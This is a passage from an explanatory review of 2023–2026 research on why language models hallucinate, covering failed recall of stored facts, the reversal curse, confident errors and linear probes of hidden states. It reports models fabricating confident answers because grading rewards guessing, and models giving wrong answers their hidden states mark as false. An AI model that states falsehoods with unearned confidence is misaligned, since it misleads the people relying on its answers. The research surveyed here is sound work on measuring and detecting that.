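Those tests don't show what happens to an assistant trained on such rewards. Moon compared four open models before and after preference training. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy grew by about 9 percentage points. Their accuracy hardly changed, and neither did their ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, so the models seem to have kept the information about which answers to doubt. But their scores under the stated rule for abstention improved after preference training, so the training doesn't simply make models guess more. The comparison is observational and covers four related training methods.

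Finished chatbots tend to sound sure when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging was therefore only slightly better than chance at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, with an AUROC of 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the models attempted to answer a question that left out necessary context, as "What does PGGB stand for?" arguably does, they pointed out the missing context or stated an assumption only 5.7% of the time. These figures reflect all stages of training together, so they can't show how much of the confident tone comes from human ratings.

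### Whether incentives are the whole explanation

Kalai and colleagues call hallucination an outcome of training objectives and incentives because a model can avoid it without gaining knowledge. OpenAI's summary, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can easily say so, while a model with a little Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer is. Abstaining therefore doesn't always require great capability, and it can be easier for the weaker model. But today's chatbots more often face the harder case, because they have some knowledge of almost everything.

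Mohsin and colleagues agree that right-or-wrong grading rewards fabrication, but list it as only one of four sources of hallucination, alongside theoretical limits, flawed data and a trade-off between creativity and accuracy. They still call hallucination an intrinsic property of language models. Much of their disagreement with Kalai and colleagues is over whether abstention counts as a failure. They object that "refusing to answer reveals incompleteness".

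The tests with stated penalties are a more serious challenge. Wang and colleagues conclude that current models lack the "strategic agency" to turn uncertainty into good decisions, which would make the failure a capability deficit even if bad incentives produced it. Chen and colleagues define capability broadly, which counts against this conclusion where rewording the prompt or a little further training brings out the right behavior. Moon cites earlier work in which frontier models made better choices when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and weighing the stakes. This suggests that at least some models have a latent capacity for such decisions.

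The incentive account also predicts that models will fabricate less if the main benchmarks start to penalize errors, but nobody has properly tested this. GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can cut errors sharply with a small loss of accuracy, but OpenAI achieved this while most leaderboards still rewarded guessing. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that, outside a test, users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers. The model then has to estimate how much harm an invented answer would do, which is greater for the weight limit of an elevator than for the meaning of an acronym.

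## Errors about facts the model has stored

A model that guesses a birthday because graders reward guessing may have no better answer to give, but models also make false statements about facts they have stored. Skeptics and alignment researchers both cite these recall failures as support for their views, and several research groups measured them in 2026.

The largest of these studies, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and graded more than four million answers. Its title refers to two kinds of error that an accuracy score doesn't distinguish. An empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is a fact it stored but can't retrieve when asked.

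### How to test whether a model has stored a fact

Outsiders can't inspect the parameters of GPT-5 or Gemini, so Calderon and colleagues inferred which facts the models had stored from their behavior. One fact comes from the Wikipedia article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of the band Friends Again. The researchers gave each model the opening of the article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and checked whether the model supplied it. In a second task, they added a question to the end of the same passage, asking who the bassist was. A model that learned the article in pretraining should do well on both tasks because they closely resemble the original text.

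To test knowledge, they took the passage away and asked four short questions. Two direct questions, in different wordings, asked for the bassist who helped form Love and Money. Two reverse questions asked which band Paterson had formed with the members of Friends Again. Each model answered every question eight times. If c of its replies were correct and i were incorrect, its grade on question q was

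g(q) = c / (c + i)

The researchers say a model encodes a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks with the passage, and knows the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four short questions. They turned off thinking for the encoding tasks so that a model couldn't work out a fact it had not stored. They tested knowledge both with and without thinking.

The table gives results for six of the models as percentages of all the facts. The last three columns add up to the first, apart from rounding.

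| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

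GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts. When they answered without thinking first, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts despite having encoded them. The share of facts that the Gemma models had not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest. As the models grew, more of their errors concerned facts they had encoded.

These facts come from an encyclopedia that developers are likely to favor in training, and Calderon and colleagues caution that the results may not hold elsewhere. Even GPT-5 may well have failed to store a birthday that appears once on an obscure web page.

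### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A model passes the encoding test if it succeeds on either of two tasks, both with a long cue, but it passes the knowledge test only if it succeeds on all four short questions. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each task, with or without the long cue, and its results were independent. It would pass the encoding test 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²) and the knowledge test only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). It would seem unable to recall about a third of the facts it had stored, although it found every task equally easy.

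Real results aren't independent, so this arithmetic exaggerates the effect. The breakdown by question type gives a better estimate. Of the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it passed both direct questions on 82.9% and both reverse questions on 74%, but all four on only about 65%. Testing knowledge with only the direct questions would therefore cut the shortfall among encoded facts from about 35% to 17%. That is still a large share, given that the model can complete these facts from a passage but misses them when asked directly.

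The definitions also complicate the finding about rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that rare facts are mostly in the model but hard to reach. But a modest difference in difficulty could produce a similar gap. If the model passed each short question 96% of the time for popular facts and 89% for rare ones, it would pass all four 85% of the time for popular facts and 63% for rare ones.

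The passage may help the model recall a stored fact, or it may narrow the possible answers enough to make a correct guess likely. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from the passage, and their main results held at much stricter thresholds than 0.5. But a correct answer given with the passage is still weaker evidence that the model has stored the fact than a correct answer to a plain question.

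### What thinking recovers

Letting a model think before it answers can test for stored facts without adding a cue. In models trained to do this, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall without it, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Its effect on recall is surprising because naming a band's bassist, for example, takes no chain of reasoning.

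Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking could make a model's answers more varied, so that it gives the right one more often by chance. It could let the model infer the answer from other facts, as when a model asked where Oasis first played recalls which Manchester clubs hosted new bands in the early 1990s. Or it could help the model retrieve the fact itself by first bringing up related material that serves as a cue, as the Wikipedia passage does.

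The researchers rule out luck as the main explanation because thinking made these models more consistently right across the eight attempts. They favor retrieval over inference because the gains were concentrated in encoded facts. They acknowledge that inference could also explain some of this pattern, because a model that has not encoded a fact is also likely to have little related knowledge from which to infer it.

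In the Gemma models, which had no special training in thinking, a prompt to reason step by step made correct answers less consistent. The ability to retrieve facts by reasoning may therefore depend on such training, though the model families differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Rewording a question is less reliable. Calderon and colleagues compared formal and conversational wordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference in any of them. Kim and colleagues searched for any rewording that worked, and found one for 62–64% of the questions that two small open models first got wrong. Both results can hold because a model may answer a given question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another, even though no wording is better on average. But on the recovered questions, the models typically answered correctly under only 13–17% of the rewordings, which could reasonably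 be attributed to luck rather than knowledge.

### The reversal curse

Models can recall some stored facts only in the direction they learned them. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description, the models were no more likely to supply the right name than random words, according to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

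Prediction training may explain why a model can recall a fact in one direction but not the other. Training on a sentence that begins "Daphne Barrington is the director of" adjusts the model's parameters so that the film's title becomes more likely to follow. That step does not make her name more likely to follow the title. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation by comparing two models with different training objectives. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. Changing the fine-tuning method then raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

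Models that learn a fact in one order often fail to recall it in the other, which is known as the reversal curse. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare and may never appear in the other order. The researchers trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and this greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

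The reversal curse is good evidence for Marcus's complaint that language models lack stable records, since a database that links directors to films can look up either one from the other. Calderon and colleagues infer instead that models learn the association in both directions but struggle to recall it in one. The models they tested did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from four options. In multiple choice, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions.

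That inference is doubtful, because multiple choice lets a model use the direction it learned. If the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue, the model can consider each band in turn and check whether it recalls Bobby Paterson as the bassist. It would then recognize the right band without having stored a link from the bassist to the band. The result still shows that the stored fact is enough to answer the question once the candidates are available. Thinking may help by generating such candidates. When GPT-5 used thinking, the gap between its direct and reverse recall shrank from about nine percentage points to two.

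### Right facts, wrong scientist

A model may also recall the relevant facts separately and still fail to use them together. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a test for such cases, called TrapQA, in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Its main part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a person in terms that fit both scientists, then adds one fact that rules out one of them.

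One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture, became a foreign member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether each man had received the prize. A model that answers yes for Einstein and no for Witten has the information it needs to choose Witten.

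Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low thinking setting, chose the wrong scientist in 699 cases, or 23.9%. In about 61% of these errors, it had answered both factual questions correctly. Across all the models and settings, this share of errors ranged from 36% to 80%. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, the errors almost disappeared, with none in six of the eight settings.

The factual questions only require a yes or a no, so a model can get one right by luck, but getting both right by luck seems rare. A model that guessed at random would get both wrong as often as it got both right, and Claude got both wrong in only 9 of its 699 errors. A model that said "no" whenever it was unsure would not get both right either, since the correct answers always differ. Luck on one question may be common, but knowing one fact is enough to favor the right scientist. For example, a model that knows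 Einstein won the prize can rule him out even if it knows nothing about Witten.

Missing knowledge still mattered. Claude's error rate was 19% when it had both facts right and about 40% when it didn't. The share of errors made despite correct facts also depends on how much a model knows. It was highest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 78–80%, partly because Gemini answered both factual questions correctly on at least 97% of all the items, so few of its errors could have come from ignorance. Gemini chose the wrong scientist only about 3% of the time. (Hu and colleagues used Gemini to write the questions, so they advise against comparing its score with the others.)

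Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to shortcuts learned in pretraining. Many models recommend walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, because short distances are usually associated with walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. In a second set of 500 similar everyday questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The prompts contained all the information needed, so these errors can't come from a missing fact about the world.

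According to a theorem in the paper, a model follows the shortcut when the shortcut's associations were sufficiently more frequent in training. But the theorem assumes that, once the two candidates are given, the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between them. The result depends mostly on that assumption, and the decisive fact is in the rest of the prompt. The researchers couldn't measure training frequencies in commercial models. They did test whether models simply prefer famous names, but every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. They conjecture that the shortcut links particular people with particular awards or fields.

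Extra thinking cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%, but it barely helped GPT-5.2 and didn't help Gemini. By the standard of Chen and colleagues, Claude had the latent capacity to answer many of the questions it got wrong. A skeptic would say that using two known facts together to answer one question is itself a capability, and one that people expect of anyone who knows both facts. TrapQA also requires a choice between two names, so its errors aren't free inventions like "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and Hu and colleagues exclude open-ended fabrication and abstention from their conclusions.

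### The moment a model chooses an answer

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked for the right answer in the probabilities a model computes just before it gives a wrong one. An answer can have several accepted forms, which begin with different tokens. The researchers add up the probabilities of all those first tokens to get what they call the probability mass on the correct concept, c:

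P_mass(c) = Σ P(v | question), summed over every token v that begins an accepted form of c

In Yeom and colleagues' main example, the right answer is St Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The model gives "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "St" 0.115 and "C", presumably for "Cathedral", 0.131. Yeom and colleagues give the total probability of the correct concept as 0.501, nearly all of it on these three tokens. The token "Mos", which begins "Moscow", has a probability of 0.312. The researchers had the model always pick the single most probable token, so it picks "Mos" and answers wrongly, because the correct concept's higher total probability is split across several tokens.

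The team studied models from the Qwen and Llama families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on 3,000 trivia questions each. They counted an error as a commitment failure if the model put at least 0.2 of its probability mass on the correct concept. In the nine instruct models, 16–47% of errors were commitment failures, and the share rose with model size in both families. In the paper's subtitle, the team writes that larger models "misfire despite knowing the answer".

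This would be important evidence for the control reading if the measure captured knowledge of the answer, but in about 80% of the cases it may capture only a shared first token. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model outputs Adam Levine, the token "Adam" counts toward the correct concept. A model that had stored nothing about Adam Smith and gave nearly all its probability to Adam Levine would score close to 1. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that when the first tokens match, the measure can't show whether the model knows the right answer.

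Some of these cases may not be errors. The researchers marked a reply as wrong if it contained none of the listed names, so a correct answer in an unlisted form would count as a hallucination. In the two largest instruct models, 77–83% of the answers that began with a correct first token also matched an accepted answer on the second token.

A stricter group contains only the errors whose first token begins no accepted form of the answer, as in the St Basil's example. Llama with 70 billion parameters made 1,659 errors, of which 780 were commitment failures, and 170 of those fall in the stricter group. Across the nine instruct models, the stricter group makes up 3–10% of errors. Even that may overestimate the share of errors made despite the right answer being available, because probability on "Saint" could belong to other saints.

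Within the stricter group, vote splitting explains few of the large instruct models' errors. Their probability on the correct concept was usually concentrated on a single form. They erred because a wrong token had more probability than all the correct ones combined, 1.65 times as much in the median case for the largest Qwen model. Grouping tokens by meaning before choosing one corrected only about 2% of the stricter group in the two largest instruct models, and about 6% in the corresponding base models.

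A model in this position assigns the most probability to one answer but considerable probability to another. Its errors are closer to an ignored signal than to an overridden answer, in which a model has the truth and gives something else. The likelier answer is the best it can give if it must choose, but its reply doesn't reflect how divided the probabilities were. A developer who wanted to reduce these errors could train the model to express doubt.

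Yeom and colleagues' best evidence about training is the average probability that models gave the wrong token. In the stricter group, this probability rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen instruct models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama instruct models, but it stayed at about 0.3 in base models. Post-training therefore seems to make large models favor one token more strongly, whether that token is right or wrong. This fits Moon's finding that preference training widened the gap between confidence and accuracy.

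However, post-training doesn't explain why commitment failures make up a larger share of errors in larger models. That share also rose with size in the Llama base models, from 18% to 40%, and it was about the same in the largest Qwen base model (42%) as in its instruct version (41%). Larger base and instruct models both seem to put more probability on correct first tokens, even when they answer incorrectly.

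It is also unclear whether any of this applies to full sentences. According to the paper's main text, when one Qwen model gave wrong answers in full sentences, the average mass on the correct concept was 0.77 at the point where the answer began. According to an appendix, the mass was near zero throughout in the same kind of test. The trivia results therefore can't yet support a claim about the longer answers people usually get from chatbots.

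### Confident errors despite knowledge

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) isolates errors that models make with high certainty even though they have the knowledge to answer correctly. These errors are too consistent to be only noise, and they also occur in large models. Certainty was a poorer guide to hallucination in instruct models than in base models. Methods that use uncertainty to reduce hallucination failed on these errors.

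This finding supports the control reading because if a model can give the right answer, its error isn't due to a missing fact. But the finding also weakens that reading. If the model is as certain when it is wrong as when it is right, developers can't use its certainty to train it to avoid these errors. Having the model abstain when it is unsure wouldn't prevent them either.

Yeom and colleagues suggest that the same tendency to commit to one answer produces both confident truths and confident falsehoods, so a high probability can't distinguish them. TrapQA's errors are hard to detect for a similar reason. On a small Llama model, three detectors based on uncertainty separated wrong choices from right ones with AUROCs of only 0.53–0.58, just above chance. The hidden states, which researchers can read with probes, could still contain a more useful signal.

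### Deficit, control failure or neither

The argument that failed recall is a control failure is strongest for the facts that thinking recovers. Thinking adds no information, so a fact that GPT-5 can state only after thinking was within its capacity in Chen and colleagues' sense. But the researchers had turned thinking off, and a model that lacks the computation it needs to find an answer is not pursuing some other aim. For the 11–12% of facts that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded but didn't know even with thinking, the evidence of capacity comes from the Wikipedia passage. Chen and colleagues' definition excludes techniques that add something new, and a hundred words about the band are arguably new information.

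These results partly support Marcus. He requires a world model to be a stable record that the system can use, which is close to what Calderon and colleagues mean by knowing a fact. By that standard, GPT-5 knew about 62% of the facts without thinking and about 84% with it. Those figures contradict the claim that language models have no such records, but a database containing the same facts would score well above both without a thinking step.

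The remedies don't settle whether these errors are a capability deficit or a control failure either. Calderon and colleagues recommend post-training and thinking for stored facts that a model fails to recall, which makes the errors look like a control failure. But Golovneva and colleagues reduced the reversal curse by changing how a model learns from text, which is how a developer would address a missing capability.

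When a model fails to give a correct answer it has stored, the failure is better described as a deficit than as a control failure, provided that "deficit" refers to access and not storage. The model can't reliably recall the fact when asked an ordinary question, and more computation often helps. Nothing in Calderon and colleagues' results suggests that training led the models away from answers they could readily give.

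Failed recall explains why a model doesn't give the right answer, but not why it gives a false one. Calderon and colleagues compare failed recall to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, but people in that state know they haven't found the word. The study doesn't establish whether models have any such awareness, because its prompts called for only an answer and its grading excluded replies that didn't attempt one.

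The strongest models could recall 10–20% of the facts only with thinking, which is slow and expensive to use on every question. To use it only when needed, a model would have to detect that its first answer was unreliable. Calderon and colleagues describe this as a problem of metacognition, meaning knowledge of what one knows. A model that could detect unreliable answers would also have the signal it needs to say "I don't know".

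## What probes of hidden states show about truth

The studies of failed recall use a model's output to infer what it has stored. When a developer has published a model's parameters, researchers can also record its hidden states. If these distinguish true answers from false ones better than the model's output does, some fabrications would arise even though the model had represented the truth, as many alignment researchers suspect. If they do no better than the output, a capability deficit is the simpler explanation.

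### How to build a linear probe

To build a linear probe, a researcher first collects statements that are clearly true or clearly false. The researcher runs the model on each one and records the hidden state at a chosen layer, often at the last token. A real hidden state contains thousands of numbers, but imagine a model that has only two:

| Statement | Truth | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (3, 1) |
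| Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1 | True | (5, 3) |
| Paris is in Peru | False | (1, 2) |
| Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34 | False | (1, 4) |

The next step is to find a direction in which the true statements differ from the false ones. The simplest choice is the average true state minus the average false state, which is (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1). To score a new statement, the researcher takes the dot product of its hidden state with this direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results:

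score = θ · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, θ is the direction and b is a constant, −5 in this example, chosen so that the point halfway between the two averages scores zero. A new statement with the hidden state (4, 3) scores 3 × 4 − 1 × 3 − 5 = 4, so the probe labels it true. A statement with the hidden state (1, 1) scores −3, so the probe labels it false.

Many studies instead choose θ and b by logistic regression, which converts each score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts θ and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. A score of 4 becomes 98% and a score of −3 becomes 5%. The model's own parameters don't change. Researchers keep probes simple because a large network trained on hidden states might compute the answer itself. They also test each probe on new statements because, with thousands of numbers per hidden state and only a few hundred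 statements, some direction will usually separate the training examples by chance.

### A probe trained without labels

A probe trained on human labels may learn what people believe instead of what is true, much as ARC's "human simulator" does. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

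The researchers write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record both hidden states. They subtract the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. The probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The researchers then look for the θ and b with the lowest average loss, where the loss on each question is

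[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. For "Are cats mammals?", probabilities of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 for the first pair.

This probe was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for any bias toward one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt, to see whether the models would imitate them. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on it rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is close to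 an overridden answer, but most of the models resisted the misleading examples, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

The loss does not refer to truth, so any property that belongs to exactly one of the two versions will satisfy it, including being what most people would say. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes an implicit assumption of the method, that knowledge is the most prominent difference left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. The most prominent remaining difference may not be knowledge.

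### Early results with labeled statements

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) reported that a model's hidden states can be used to detect whether a statement is true. They trained a small neural network on hidden states from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested it on subjects it had not been trained on, such as cities or animals. It was right about 83% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 54% when a model was prompted to label the statements itself. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) later reproduced both figures in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) argued that truth corresponds to a direction in hidden states that carries over from one domain of facts to another. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, found that the hidden states of LLaMA models differed between genuine and fabricated answers.

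Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false statements by inserting random wrong terms, as in "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A probe could detect these from the mismatched words alone. Servedio and colleagues replaced them with false statements to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones, and average accuracy fell to 74–77%. That is still well above chance, so the probes were detecting more than odd wording.

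### Probing answers that models wrote themselves

A probe for hallucination has to work on a model's own answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested such probes in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, using the base and instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets. They let the models answer freely, labeled each answer right or wrong, and trained probes to predict those labels.

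The probe's performance depended heavily on which token it read. In the answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal was strongest at "Hartford", but earlier studies had usually read the final token or the end of the question. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, reading the answer itself instead of the final token raised the AUROC for Mistral's instruct model from 0.71 to 0.85. The table compares this probe with the best output-based method in Orgad and colleagues' main comparison, which included methods that used the model's token probabilities and methods that asked the model whether its answer was correct.

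| Instruct model | Dataset | Best output score (AUROC) | Probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Trivia | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | Pronouns (Winobias) | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | Trivia | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B | Pronouns (Winobias) | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B | Mathematics | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The probe did better in every comparison, but on trivia, the task closest to fabrication, it did only slightly better than scores based on Llama's output. The probe also had the advantage of being trained on labeled answers from the same dataset, while the output scores used no labels. On Winobias, where the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to, asking Mistral whether its answer was correct did worse than guessing. This suggests the prompt failed to elicit what the model could have reported.

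Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and had the probe choose one. Accuracy improved on all three tasks, by 30–40 percentage points for some groups of questions. They concluded that a model may encode the correct answer yet consistently generate a wrong one. But the largest gains came on questions where the model had no preference for the right answer, and any other method of choosing would also have the most room to help there. On trivia questions that the model already mostly got right, the probe added very little.

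A probe that detects an error may not reveal the correct answer. It might flag "Hartford" as a shaky guess without providing any information about the real capital. Some of Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that their probes detect this kind of uncertainty. The probes identified questions on which a model scattered its guesses over many answers with AUROCs of 0.84–0.90, but were much worse at identifying questions on which the model kept repeating the same wrong answer, with AUROCs of 0.59–0.67.

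### Hidden knowledge and the Volvo B58

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a test that uncertainty alone can't pass. A model must rank the right answers to a question above the wrong ones. They define its knowledge of a fact as

K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

K depends on how researchers score the answers. An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can also use its hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score they can find.

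One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also has an engine called the B58. The table shows how Google's Gemma 2 9B scored six candidate answers in three ways. The second score is the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
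|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, which counts as perfect knowledge. But K measures only order, so a probe can get a perfect score while giving correct answers low probabilities. This one gives "Volvo" an 8% chance of being right, barely more than "BMW Group", and gives even "Volvo Buses" less than 50%.

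Gekhman and colleagues ran the test on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using instruct versions of Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe measured more knowledge than any external score, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Llama's gap was small because it did comparatively well when asked whether each answer was correct. Asking this directly gave the best external score in every setting, so models can confirm some correct answers that they fail to give unprompted.

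Most surprisingly, the probe sometimes ranked the correct answer first even when the model had never given it. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 attempts were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list of candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one on 9% of all the questions. The training examples could have biased the probe against this result. The right examples were the model's own first choices and the wrong ones came from more random sampling, which could have taught the probe to favor answers the model was likely to give.

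These cases are failures of recall. The model had almost no chance of generating "Volvo Buses", so it didn't retrieve that answer and then override it with BMW. Nor does the result clearly meet Chen and colleagues' standard for a latent capacity, because the model could recognize the answer but not produce it, and someone who already knew the answer had to supply it. When the probe could choose only among answers the models had written, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing correct answers would have raised it to 32.0%.

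The models in this study are small because sampling and grading so many answers is expensive. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found a similar advantage in models with up to 70 billion parameters. A linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen labeled examples often estimated economic statistics, especially less common ones, more accurately than the language model's written answers did. But this may not mean the language model had stored the figures. A region's unemployment rate is related to its income and industries, and a probe trained on labeled examples could combine such information into an estimate that the language model had never learned.

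### Right answers in the middle layers

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied how far a right answer gets before a wrong one replaces it. They tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1–8 billion parameters, using 500 factual questions for each. When a model did not favor the first token of the right answer, they compared that token's score in the middle layers with the scores of up to eight decoys, which were first tokens of other answers to the same kind of question. They called the failure readable if the right token outscored every decoy.

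The study used three methods to read the layers. The first applied the model's own final step, which turns hidden states into token scores, to earlier layers. The second did the same after correcting for differences between the layers, and the third used a trained probe. The answer was readable in 23–43% of the failures, depending on the model and the method. A control probe trained on random labels flagged 10–15%, about the rate expected by chance when one token competes with eight others. But all three methods agreed on only 10–16% of the failures, so estimates of how often a model "has" the answer depend heavily on the method used.

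Ruscio and Thompson then edited the final hidden state to give the right token as much support as it typically had when the model answered correctly. This made it the top choice in 83–92% of failures, compared with less than 1% for random edits of the same size. The edit requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can't be used to correct a model in practice. In all eight models, it fixed readable failures less often than unreadable ones in which the right token had trailed by a similar amount, so a readable answer is not one that the model almost gave.

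When the edit fixed the first token, the rest of the answer often still went wrong, and only 31–38% of full answers were correct. Yeom and colleagues' measure of commitment failures has the same limitation because it also relied on first tokens. Ruscio and Thompson report that an error in an earlier version of their study distorted several numbers and one conclusion. The figures here come from the corrected version.

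### Negation and transfer

The main objection to probes is that they may detect something that only correlates with truth in the training examples. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the methods of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues and found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". The tests used a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, according to their online summary, *still no lie detector for llms*.

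Negation shows why this can happen. In the two-number example, the first number might reflect only that "Paris" and "France" often occur together. That would be enough to separate the four training statements, because none of them contains "not". But a probe that had learned this association instead of truth would give the false statement "Paris is not in France" a high score and the true statement "Paris is not in Peru" a low one.

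Researchers can add negated statements to a probe's training data. Orgad and colleagues cite work by Lennart Bürger and others in which more varied training data helped probes generalize. Adding data can address any particular failure, but nobody can include every property that might accompany truth. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that, even if language models have beliefs, there are conceptual reasons to expect these methods to miss them.

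Orgad and colleagues' own probes also transferred poorly. When they trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it usually did better than chance but rarely better than the model's token probabilities, even though they counted a probe as successful if its verdicts were reliably backwards. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several "skill-specific" signals instead of one general sign of truth. This is less of a problem for detecting fabricated facts, since a developer could train a probe on factual questions alone.

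Servedio and colleagues challenged that hope too. They asked Meta's Llama 2 and OPT models each trivia question ten times and kept the questions that a given model got right about half the time. They then trained probes on answers to questions from some quiz websites and tested them on answers to another site's questions. The probes' average accuracy was only 56–59%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

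Two differences help explain why Orgad and colleagues did so much better on trivia. First, Servedio and colleagues followed Azaria and Mitchell in reading the hidden state at the last token rather than at the answer itself. Second, they kept only questions of similar difficulty. In an ordinary set, some questions are easy for the model and others are hard, and a probe can predict many errors just by telling them apart. Orgad and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, before Mistral had written any of its answer. Servedio and colleagues' probes had to tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question, which is much closer to detecting truth, and they could barely do it.

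### Why a probe and an answer disagree

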